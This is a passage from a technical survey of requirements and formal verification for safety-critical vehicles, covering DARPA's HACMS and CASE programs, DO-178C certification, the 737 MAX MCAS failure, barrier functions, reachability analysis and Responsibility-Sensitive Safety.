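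Suppose, for example, that the specification requires the monitor to command a full stop whenever the vehicle is outside the zone. A vehicle that crosses the boundary at 10 meters per second and brakes at 2 meters per second squared travels another 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 meters before stopping. The monitor meets its specification, but the vehicle still ends up 25 meters into forbidden airspace. Draper's testers found a mistake of this kind in a ground vehicle. They could make it crash into obstacles because its braking model was poor.

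### Attacks on the finished vehicles

After phase 1, the Red Team had another six weeks with the quadcopter, again with all the code and documents, and could not break in by radio. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the testers had also sat in on design meetings. Their failure is therefore better evidence than outsiders' failure would be.

In the more severe phase 2 test, the testers received root access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code there, as if they had already taken over the camera software. They still could not escape from the partition or disrupt either vehicle's operation. When they attacked from inside the quadcopter in flight, they destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working.

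Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that, in a later demonstration, attackers got into the camera of a quadcopter running conventional software, overwrote the quadcopter's encryption keys and flew it to their own base. They could take over the whole vehicle through the camera because nothing isolated the camera from the keys.

In February 2017, the Little Bird faced two attacks in flight, with a safety pilot on board. One used a compromised USB device to try to spread a virus from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. The other used malicious camera software to try to change the route so that the helicopter would enter a simulated no-fly zone. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the pilot did not touch the controls.

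Published accounts of the program differ on how complete this success was. Fisher writes that in every test after the first, the Red Team failed to disrupt the re-engineered vehicles. Draper Laboratory, which was assigned to attack them, reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Besides the errors in specifications, it found weaknesses in communications security, much of which the program had ruled out of scope early on, and users who thought the tools guaranteed more than they did. Yet the Red Team's final assessment, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. The reports suggest that the proofs held up well and that the remaining problems came mostly from what people had chosen to prove or leave out.

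The tests provide little evidence about harms outside the threat model, because the same rules determined both the properties and the attacks. The phase 1 testers were not allowed to tamper with hardware, so their failure to break in is no evidence about tampering. If an authorized operator flew the Little Bird into a crowd, the helicopter would violate none of its message properties, and no tester would have counted the flight as a break-in. An attacker who steals an operator's identity could do the same, and Cofer and colleagues concede that they have no straightforward remedy. The testers could recognize the geofence failure because everybody knew what a geofence was for, but they had no such standard for harms that nobody had identified.

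### Tools that propose requirements

HACMS relied on experts to choose its properties. CASE, a later DARPA program, aimed to make the approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental", as Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, puts it. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, describe the result, a set of tools called BriefCASE. Its input is an architecture model, which is a precise description of a system's processors, its software components and the connections between them. The work then goes as follows:

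1. Engineers model the system with only its intended functions in mind.
2. Two analysis tools, GearCASE and DCRYPPS, search the model for possible vulnerabilities and propose requirements that would reduce them.
3. Systems engineers review the proposals. They either import a requirement into the model or omit it and write down why.
4. Engineers choose a change to the design that meets each imported requirement, and BriefCASE makes the change in the model.
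5. Other tools check the new design, generate code for it, and collect the evidence that it meets its requirements.

The engineers therefore still decide whether to accept or reject a proposal. BriefCASE keeps a list of the omitted requirements and the reasons for omitting them, which some certifiers may ask to see. Anyone judging the finished specification should read that list too, since a weak reason may mean the specification is missing a property.

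Cofer and colleagues use a surveillance drone as an example. Its mission computer starts with four software components: a radio, an older flight planner, a component that splits flight plans into waypoints, and a link to the flight computer. The analysis identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack and led to seven new requirements. One required command messages from the ground station to be well formed. The engineers imported this requirement as a goal, which BriefCASE marked as not yet supported.

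To meet this goal, they inserted a filter that blocks malformed messages. An engineer has to specify which messages the filter should let through, and a tool generates the filter's code and a proof that the code matches that specification. BriefCASE treats the goal as supported only if the filter has its proof, it is still connected in the right place, no other route lets messages around it, and its specification serves its purpose in the wider design. If somebody later adds a connection that bypasses the filter, the goal is no longer supported.

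The engineers also moved the planner into its own partition and added monitors. One raises an alert if the planner produces a flight plan that enters a forbidden zone or leaves a permitted one. This monitor is narrower than the HACMS geofence because it checks only the plan, so it would not raise an alert if wind blew the drone off an acceptable plan.

Engineers at Collins Aerospace with no experience of formal methods then tried BriefCASE on the avionics of the CH-47F, a military transport helicopter. They wanted to connect wireless tablets for pilots and soldiers without giving attackers a way in. The tools produced requirements, which the engineers met with filters, monitors, isolation, and checks that each tablet was running trustworthy software. They wrote the specifications for the filters and monitors with help from the researchers, and finished the demonstration on time and within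 budget. The demonstration ran in a laboratory, on processors that seL4's proofs did not yet cover.

The trial is good evidence that ordinary engineers can follow the procedure, but weaker evidence that the lists of requirements are complete, because Cofer and colleagues do not compare them with lists by independent experts. And because the tools look for cyber vulnerabilities in an architecture, they have no obvious way to generate a requirement about whom the aircraft might hurt when everything works as designed.

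### Finding the properties in new and existing code

Fisher and colleagues note that a compiler has a much more concise specification than a microkernel. This is probably because a compiler's output can be compared against the definition of the source language, which already settles how each program should behave. A microkernel has no source program to match, so its developers have to write out what each call should do.

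Vehicles have no such reference either. The three quadcopter properties are short because they leave out most of what a quadcopter is for. They require the motor controller to act on a valid command to climb, but they do not require the vehicle to go up. A complete specification would have to cover that and every other maneuver. HACMS sensibly limited itself to a few properties whose violation would clearly matter, so "verified" covers much less for the vehicle than for the compiler.

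Fisher and colleagues also advise against verifying code that already exists, because verification experts then have to extract the required properties from the code and its documentation. Developing the code and the proof together makes the properties easier to find and lets developers choose designs that are easier to prove correct. The quadcopter team followed this advice by rewriting nearly all of its software.

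Boeing could not start from scratch on the Little Bird, whose mission computer had 87,000 lines of C++. Klein and colleagues describe a gradual alternative, in which engineers put the old software in a partition on top of seL4, split it into several partitions, and then rewrite only the parts that matter most for security. The remaining old code needs no specification if its partition limits what it can affect. This saves much work, but someone still has to correctly identify the parts that matter most for security.

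Developing code and proof together also does not guarantee a correct specification. The geofence's formal statement failed to capture its purpose, even though that purpose was unusually easy to explain and, because the feature was new, nobody had to recover it from old code.

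## Tracing requirements through aviation certification

HACMS and CASE took most of their requirements from what an attacker might do. Civil aviation has an older procedure, which starts from what would happen to the people on board if something failed and works down to individual lines of code. Four documents describe it: ARP4761 covers the assessment of hazards, ARP4754 the design of an aircraft's systems, DO-178C the software, and DO-333 the use of formal methods on that software. Two American standards bodies publish them, SAE International the ARPs and RTCA the DOs. All four are guidance rather than law, so a manufacturer may depart from them but then has to convince the regulator some other way. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which explains parts of the current edition of ARP4754, also contains only recommendations.

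DO-178C has around 71 objectives for how developers write requirements, check them, and connect them to code and tests, according to *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022). It does not specify what an aircraft's software must do, such as when a thrust reverser may open. Engineers have to work that out for each aircraft, beginning with the hazard assessment.

### From a hazard to a line of code

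A thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forward to slow an airplane after landing. The example below is simplified, and its component failure rates and timings are made up.

Engineers first list the airplane's functions and the ways each can fail, and rate each failure by its effect. This is the functional hazard assessment. A reverser that stays shut after landing lengthens the landing run. One that opens in flight can make the airplane uncontrollable, so the engineers rate that failure Catastrophic. For a large passenger airplane, the rating determines both a probability target and a software level:

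| Category | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the airplane, many deaths | below 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | below 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, smaller safety margins | below 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | below 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
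| No safety effect | None | none | E | 0 |

The scale depends on the type of aircraft. EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, notes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that a catastrophic failure may call for only level C in many small private airplanes.

The engineers next design the system so that a computer can unlock the reverser only when it receives two independent signals, one showing that the airplane is on the ground and one showing that the pilot has pulled the reverse lever. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a false ground signal has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a false lever signal 10⁻⁴, the probability of both is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the target. The multiplication is valid only if nothing can cause both failures at once. A real design would also need a lock outside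 this computer, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

The calculation contains no figure for a mistake in the program. Software doesn't wear out, and there is no accepted way to give a programming error a failure rate. The software gets a level instead, in this case A, and the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply and how many of them need an independent checker. The requirement then passes through four forms:

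- System requirement: the reverser unlocks only when the airplane is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse.
- High-level requirement: the software turns on the unlock signal only when the lever reads "reverse" and the switches on both main landing-gear legs have read "compressed" for at least 0.2 seconds.
- Low-level requirement: every 20 milliseconds, add one to a counter if both switches read "compressed", and otherwise set it to zero. Turn on the signal if the counter is at least 10 and the lever reads "reverse".
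- Code: `count = (left && right) ? count + 1 : 0; unlock = (count >= 10) && lever;`

A high-level requirement describes the software's behavior from outside, while a low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The step from the system requirement to the high-level requirement relies on the environment assumption that compressed switches mean the airplane is on the ground, just as Jackson's lift example relied on an assumption about its brake.

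Developers record the links between these forms in both directions, so they can find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that they also have to test that the software satisfies each requirement, including how it behaves with bad inputs and failed equipment. Testers write the tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code they exercise. If the tests don't reach some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

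The reverser example contains an error that complete tracing would not reveal. Ten readings taken 20 milliseconds apart span only 180 milliseconds, because there are nine intervals between them. The code implements the low-level requirement exactly, so a test based on that requirement would pass. To find the error, someone has to compare the low-level requirement with the high-level one and notice that the counter must reach 11.

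### Requirements that developers add

The high-level requirement also doesn't specify what the software should do when a switch sends no reading. Suppose the developers decide it should use the last valid reading, so that a brief dropout doesn't delay the reverser on landing. This is a derived requirement, meaning one that developers add during design and that doesn't trace directly to a higher-level requirement. Design work produces many of these, so a specification that lists none is suspect.

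Tracing can't show that a derived requirement is right, since there is no higher-level requirement to compare it with. DO-178C therefore requires developers to justify it and send it back to the people responsible for the safety assessment.

In this case, those people would find a problem. Both switches share a connector. Suppose it works loose during the takeoff run on one flight in 10,000. The last valid readings were "compressed", so the software treats the airplane as on the ground for the whole flight. If flights last an hour, the probability of a false ground signal rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴, and the probability of the catastrophe rises to 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The programmers could easily miss this because they were not working from the fault tree, and the safety engineers could miss it because the rule did not exist when they drew the tree.

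One fix is to treat a missing reading as "not compressed". An airplane with a loose connector would then land without reverse thrust, and the safety engineers would have to confirm that this is acceptable.

### When a proof may replace a test

DO-333, which RTCA published alongside DO-178C, allows developers to use formal analysis in place of many reviews and tests. They have to justify three things:

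- Every notation has a precise, unambiguous mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
- The developers have stated every assumption behind the analysis, such as the range of a sensor's readings, and have given grounds for it.

Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, lists the three families of methods that DO-333 covers: deductive methods, model checking and abstract interpretation. Each would help with the reverser in a different way. Once someone has translated the high-level requirement into logic, it might read

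∀t (Unlock(t) → Lever(t) ∧ ∀s ∈ [t − 0.2, t] (Left(s) ∧ Right(s))).

A model checker explores every sequence of readings that the low-level requirement allows. It would find one in which the switches first read "compressed" at time 0 and the signal comes on at 180 milliseconds, which violates the formula. Abstract interpretation computes limits on the values a program's variables can take. It would show that if the counter is an 8-bit number, it overflows to zero after about five seconds on the ground, which turns off the unlock signal in the middle of the landing run. A deductive proof, usually built with a program called a theorem prover, could establish that n readings taken T milliseconds apart span (n − 1)T milliseconds, whatever values of n and T a later version of the software uses.

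Developers still have to run some tests, because an analysis of source code can't show how the finished program behaves on the actual processor. They also have to show that what they proved about the source code still holds after compilation. A proof doesn't run the code, so they can't measure which parts of the code it exercised. They have to show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them.

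NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that developers generally have to qualify any tool that produces certification evidence, which means showing that the tool is dependable. It also reports that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified.

In 2012, NASA commissioned worked examples for developers and certifiers. The resulting report, *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014), applied a theorem prover, a model checker and abstract interpretation to different aspects of a two-channel flight guidance system. The system compares the airplane's actual state with the desired one and computes steering commands. The evidence was meant to meet verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C, which include showing that high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, that low-level requirements comply with them, and that the source code complies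 with the low-level requirements.

Cofer and Miller add that each technique has strengths and weaknesses and could serve documents and objectives other than the ones they chose. Their studies show that formal evidence can fit the objectives, but because they did not attempt a complete certification, the studies do not show how much of a whole project it could cover or at what cost.

### What went wrong with MCAS

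The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the hazard assessment is wrong. Its new engines tended to push the nose up when the airplane flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

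NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigators, reports that MCAS as first delivered pushed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. On both accident flights the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who listed reliance on a single sensor among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. That flight had more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in its last six minutes.

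MCAS appears to have met its detailed requirements. The movements in the flight recorders match the logic the NTSB describes, and the NTSB attributes them to false sensor readings rather than to a programming error. But MCAS failed higher-level requirements. *Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020), Senate testimony by the father of a passenger killed in the second crash, quotes two of Boeing's internal requirements, that MCAS should "not interfere with dive recovery" and should have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". Congressional investigators reached the same view in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), which has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements".

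In Zave and Jackson's terms, the software met its specification (S), but the airplane failed its requirements (R) because the assumptions about the environment (E) were false. Those assumptions covered the sensor and the pilots, and the ones about the pilots determined the hazard rating.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS wrongly moved the stabilizer as far as it could, and rated the hazard Major. According to the NTSB, Boeing based this rating on its conclusions that pilots would readily notice the movement, could level the airplane with the control column or the trim, and would treat continued movement as a runaway stabilizer and switch off the electric trim. Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabilizer as MCAS would.

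The simulation reproduced the movement without including a fault that would cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and produces alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews on the accident flights faced all of this at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The assumption had some basis, since the crew of the Lion Air flight before the accident met the same fault, switched off the electric trim after several nose-down movements, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew seem to have used the same switches, but by then the airplane was badly out of trim. The rating depended on pilots finding this remedy quickly.

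The rating also reduced the analysis that followed. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, reproduces findings that Boeing did not have to draw a fault tree or study the effects of each component's failure for a Major rating, only for a Hazardous or Catastrophic one. These checks were the most likely to expose the mistake in the hazard assessment, since a fault tree for unwanted MCAS movement would probably have led straight to the single sensor.

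Boeing then made MCAS stronger. The Indonesian report, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that the limit on stabilizer movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, well beyond the figure in the original safety assessment. Engineers have to put such a change back through the safety assessment, as they do a derived requirement. Accounts differ on whether this happened. Stumo testified that neither Boeing nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) performed the necessary assessment. NTSB investigators report that Boeing re-evaluated the hazard with pilots in a simulator after the change and kept the rating. AirlineRatings, summarizing the Indonesian report, writes that Boeing did not simulate the full 2.5 degrees or repeated false activations. It seems most likely that Boeing did reassess the change, but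 kept the same assumptions about pilots and tested them incompletely.

FAA guidance allowed those assumptions. NTSB investigators criticized the guidance for giving no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts, and asked for better ways to validate assumptions about pilots. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as clear evidence of a flawed regulatory system, since a "compliant airplane" had crashed twice within five months. The majority party's staff wrote the committee's report, but the NTSB's findings support its point about pilot assumptions.

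A proof under DO-333 that the MCAS code met its detailed requirements would probably have succeeded, but it would not have prevented either crash. The hazard rating for MCAS depended on people responding as expected, and would have been Catastrophic if they had not. Anyone who receives a requirement from a hazard assessment should therefore ask how the rating would change if people did not respond as expected.

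### Organizing the evidence

In DARPA's ARCOS program, the DesCert team, from SRI International, Honeywell Research and the University of Washington, worked on producing certification evidence for new software. Its test case was a fail-safe module for ArduCopter, an autopilot for small rotorcraft, that detects certain failures and recovers from them. Shankar and colleagues describe a process that loosely follows DO-178C:

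1. Engineers list the hazards, argue that the list is complete, and write requirements that reduce those hazards.
2. They write the high-level requirements in CLEAR, a language in which each requirement relates inputs, outputs and internal states precisely enough for a model checker to analyze it. Another tool generates tests from the requirements, along with the correct results.
3. They describe the software's architecture, including how its parts communicate and how often they run, and write the low-level requirements as contracts on those parts.
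4. Further tools check the code against its contracts and look for general faults such as run-time errors.
5. The team stores the evidence from every step in a shared database called RACK, under common definitions of terms such as "requirement" and "test", and updates it as the design changes.

DesCert also labels each number with the physical quantity it stands for. An ordinary compiler treats airspeed and ground speed as plain numbers, so it accepts a program that mistakenly uses one in place of the other. The labels let a tool reject that program. They serve the same purpose as Jackson's designations, although a label can't prevent a sensor from reporting the wrong value.

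Shankar and colleagues judge an argument for safety by how easily a skeptical reviewer could find a flaw in it. Their cautionary example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked during or after air-to-air refueling and reached a duct carrying air at 470°C. The aircraft had a formal safety case, but Shankar and colleagues think it distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from ignition sources. A short argument built around that requirement would have made the danger easy to see.

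This is good advice for any long specification. But engineers use all of DesCert's tools after they have listed the hazards, so the tools would not catch a hazard rated too low, as Boeing's was.

The DesCert team also made its evidence compatible with the Overarching Properties, a shorter set of criteria that Michael Holloway of NASA has set out. Many safety standards prescribe how developers should work, which affects safety only indirectly. The Overarching Properties instead ask for an argument that the finished system has three qualities:

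- Intent: the developers have captured correctly and completely what people want the system to do.
- Correctness: the system does what that description requires.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Of the Overarching Properties, correctness corresponds to verification and intent to validation. Innocuity covers additions such as the reverser's rule about missing readings. MCAS had a problem of intent, because its detailed requirements did not produce the behavior that Boeing's own higher-level requirements called for. Listing intent as a separate property makes it harder to present a large body of verification evidence as proof of intent. But the Overarching Properties include no method for finding out what people want, so arguing for intent still requires something like a hazard assessment.

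### Standards for machine learning in 2026

Engineers can't trace a hazard all the way to code when a system's behavior is trained rather than programmed. Nobody can point to the numbers inside a neural network that implement "recognize a runway" the way the reverser's developers can point to the line that implements the 0.2-second rule. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis of why engineers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly explains that it may be difficult to describe learned behavior fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next, and that a model's behavior can't be separated from its training data. Some of the evidence must therefore be about the data, such as how developers selected and labeled the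 examples and whether those examples represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill the gap. The committee released a mature draft in the summer of 2025 and received extensive comments. Publication has slipped several times. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from that August, gives a target of June 2026, and the EUROCAE annual report gives the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

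EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that this general framework covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and that a second proposal would add it to the rules for individual parts of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that, as of 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

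Until these documents are final, manufacturers depend on case-by-case arrangements. EASA already applies its AI guidance papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for a particular product when the ordinary rules don't fit. The newest paper, which EASA put out for comment until August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user may be remote or absent.

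EASA suggests that regulators ask an applicant whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, a question that Boeing's simulator tests did not settle. If there is no human user during the operation, engineers can't lower a hazard's rating by assuming that a pilot will notice the failure and correct it. They have to specify what the system itself must do instead.

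## Computing a safety envelope from vehicle dynamics

When no pilot can step in to prevent a collision, engineers can use the vehicle's physics to calculate much of what the system must do. The result is a safety envelope, a set of physical states from which a controller can always keep the vehicle out of danger. A geofence requirement like the one in HACMS specifies only where the vehicle may be, while a safety envelope also accounts for its stopping distance.

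### A car and a wall

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the method with a car driving straight at a wall. With slightly different notation, the steps are:

1. Choose the state variables. Here there are two, the distance d to the wall and the speed v toward it.
2. Mark the dangerous states. The car has hit the wall if d < 0. The states with d ≥ 0 make up the constraint set.
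3. Write the equations of motion and the control limits. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the controller chooses an acceleration u between −b and b. In symbols, ḋ = −v, v̇ = u and |u| ≤ b.
4. Compute the states from which the controller can always avoid the danger. Under full braking, the car travels another v²/(2b) before it stops, so the envelope is d ≥ v²/(2b). (A car that is moving away from the wall is safe at any distance.)

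If b is 2 m/s², a car approaching at 10 m/s needs 25 meters to stop, as in the geofence example. A car at the same speed 20 meters from the wall is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the envelope because no permitted command can stop it before the wall.

The first two steps depend on human choices, the third needs measurements of the real vehicle, and only the fourth is pure mathematics. If an envelope contains the whole constraint set, its designers may have forgotten the control limits, because a vehicle with limited brakes nearly always has some states in that set from which a crash is inevitable.

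### Invariant sets and barrier functions

The envelope works because a car that starts inside it can stay inside it. A set C is forward invariant under a given controller if

x(t₀) ∈ C → x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ t₀,

where x(t) is the state at time t. A set is control invariant if at least one controller within the control limits makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant part of the constraint set is the viability kernel, which is the best envelope that any controller could achieve. For the car, it is the set found in step 4.

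Engineers can find an invariant set by hand for simple vehicles. For others, they often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path the vehicle can take under a particular controller. If the quantity starts below some level, it stays below it, so the states below that level form an invariant set. Sets found this way are safe to use but usually smaller than the viability kernel, so they stop the vehicle from doing some things it could have done safely.

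A barrier function turns an invariant set into a rule for the controller. It is a function h(x) that is zero or more inside the envelope and negative outside it. Suppose the vehicle obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Then for every state in the envelope there must be a permitted u for which

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first two terms together are the rate at which h changes, split into the part due to the vehicle's existing motion and the part due to the control. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, so h can fall quickly far inside the envelope but only slowly near the edge, and it cannot fall at the edge itself. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the main theorem, which is that if such an h exists, a controller that obeys the inequality keeps the vehicle in the envelope.

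For the car, let h = d − v²/(2b) and α(h) = h. The inequality then becomes u ≤ b(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s with b = 2 m/s², the rule is as follows:

| Distance to the wall | What the controller may do |
|---|---|
| 45 m | Accelerate as hard as it likes |
| 35 m | Hold its speed, but not accelerate |
| 30 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | Brake fully |

A safety filter can apply this rule by choosing the permitted command closest to the main controller's. The car then slows gradually instead of braking fully at the last moment. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work to put barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

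A common mistake is to use the distance as the barrier function. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so the inequality places no limit on the controller until it is too late to stop. The inequality also depends on the true state, but a controller has only an estimate from its sensors. If the sensor overstates the distance by 2 meters, a car that brakes exactly at the edge of its calculated envelope hits the wall. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts barrier functions to uncertain estimates.

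### Backward reachability

Unlike a wall, another aircraft may turn toward you. Backward reachability handles this by starting from the dangerous states and working back in time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) uses the example of a game between two aircraft, in which one tries to avoid a collision and the other tries to cause it. The backward reachable set contains every state from which the second aircraft can force a collision whatever the first does, and the safety envelope contains all other states.

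Engineers compute the envelope by dividing the state space into a grid and solving a differential equation that gives each cell a value. A value of zero or less means that avoiding a collision is no longer guaranteed. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. If each variable is split into 100 intervals, four variables produce 100 million cells and six produce a trillion.

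A backward reachable set, strictly defined, covers states that lead to danger at the end of the time horizon. With a one-hour horizon, it might miss a collision after 30 minutes if the model lets the two spacecraft pass through each other. *Hamilton--Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) therefore calls for the backward reachable tube, which covers danger at any time up to the horizon. Its dangerous states include some that would breach an orbit separation standard of the US Federal Communications Commission, but its collision-avoidance analysis instead uses a hard physical boundary around the other spacecraft. The same mathematics works for either choice but gives a different envelope.

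In the alternative, forward reachability, engineers compute everywhere the vehicles might go from where they are now. According to *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), this is too cautious because it assumes the robot car will not react to what the human driver does. Backward reachability allows for reactions. It takes more computation, but engineers can do that in advance and store the result.

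The choice of method depends mostly on the number of variables and on who else is moving. Backward reachability suits problems with few variables and an unpredictable opponent. Barrier functions work well when engineers already have an invariant set for the vehicle and want gentle corrections. If the system is too complex for either, the vehicle can simulate an escape maneuver as it travels and check only that path.

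### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car could not drive at all if it had to be safe against anything other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a highway, which can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. The only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the parking lot. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted a formal model because testing alone would take too long. They estimated that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after each change to the planning software.

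The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model requires a vehicle never to cause a collision, rather than never to be in one. It bases its idea of cause on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts have never reduced "reasonable" to a formula, so RSS is one interpretation of the duty. It formalizes five common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly and not hitting anyone from behind.

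For the last rule, suppose a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f. The front car brakes as hard as a_max,brake. During a response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a_max,accel. After that it brakes at a_min,brake or harder until it stops. The gap must cover the rear car's whole journey minus the front car's stopping distance:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake),

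or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, and the rear car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 meters.

A distance below d_min is dangerous, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It must limit its acceleration during the response time, then brake at a_min,brake or harder until the danger ends, and stay stopped if it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front. The car starts at a safe distance, and each dangerous episode ends without a collision, either at a safe distance again or with the car at rest, so the same argument applies to the next episode. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of RSS, with separate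 theorems for cars driving in the same direction and toward each other.

The theorem holds for any values of the constants, but the distance depends heavily on them:

| Change to the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |
| Response time is 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

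Suppose a manufacturer assumes its car can brake at 6 m/s² and the car follows at 22 meters, but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s, even though the proof is valid.

Nobody can derive the right constants from the equations of motion. A rear car cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake. If it assumes a very high value, it will almost never underestimate the braking, but it will hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore say that regulators should set the values, a task that standards bodies later took up. Anyone who receives an RSS specification should ask what its constants are, who chose them, and for what road conditions, because the formula doesn't give a specific distance without them.

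### Weakening a property until it can be proved

Robots that move among people raise the same difficulty. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, could not prove "the robot is never in a collision", because somebody can always drive into a robot that has stopped in a corner. They weakened the property and let obstacles move in any way up to a known top speed, rather than assuming that other vehicles behave sensibly.

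Passive safety requires only that the robot is stationary at any collision:

∀t (Collision(t) → v(t) = 0).

This is provable because it depends almost entirely on what the robot does. As a made-up example, suppose a robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², and a forklift may approach at up to 5 m/s. The robot needs 1 second and 1 meter to stop, and the forklift covers up to 5 meters in that time. If the robot starts to brake when the two are at least 6 meters apart, it will have stopped by the time they can meet.

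But the forklift may then hit the stopped robot. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a passively safe robot can still "go kamikaze" by stopping where others cannot avoid it. A car that stops in the fast lane of a highway satisfies the formula. They therefore strengthened the property again to passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave others room to stop. If the forklift driver takes 1 second to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², the forklift needs 5 + 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 10 meters to stop, so the robot must start to brake at 16 meters instead of 6.

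Each version comes with its own assumptions about the obstacles:

| Property | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Obstacles do not move |
| Passive safety | It is stationary at any collision | Obstacles have a known top speed |
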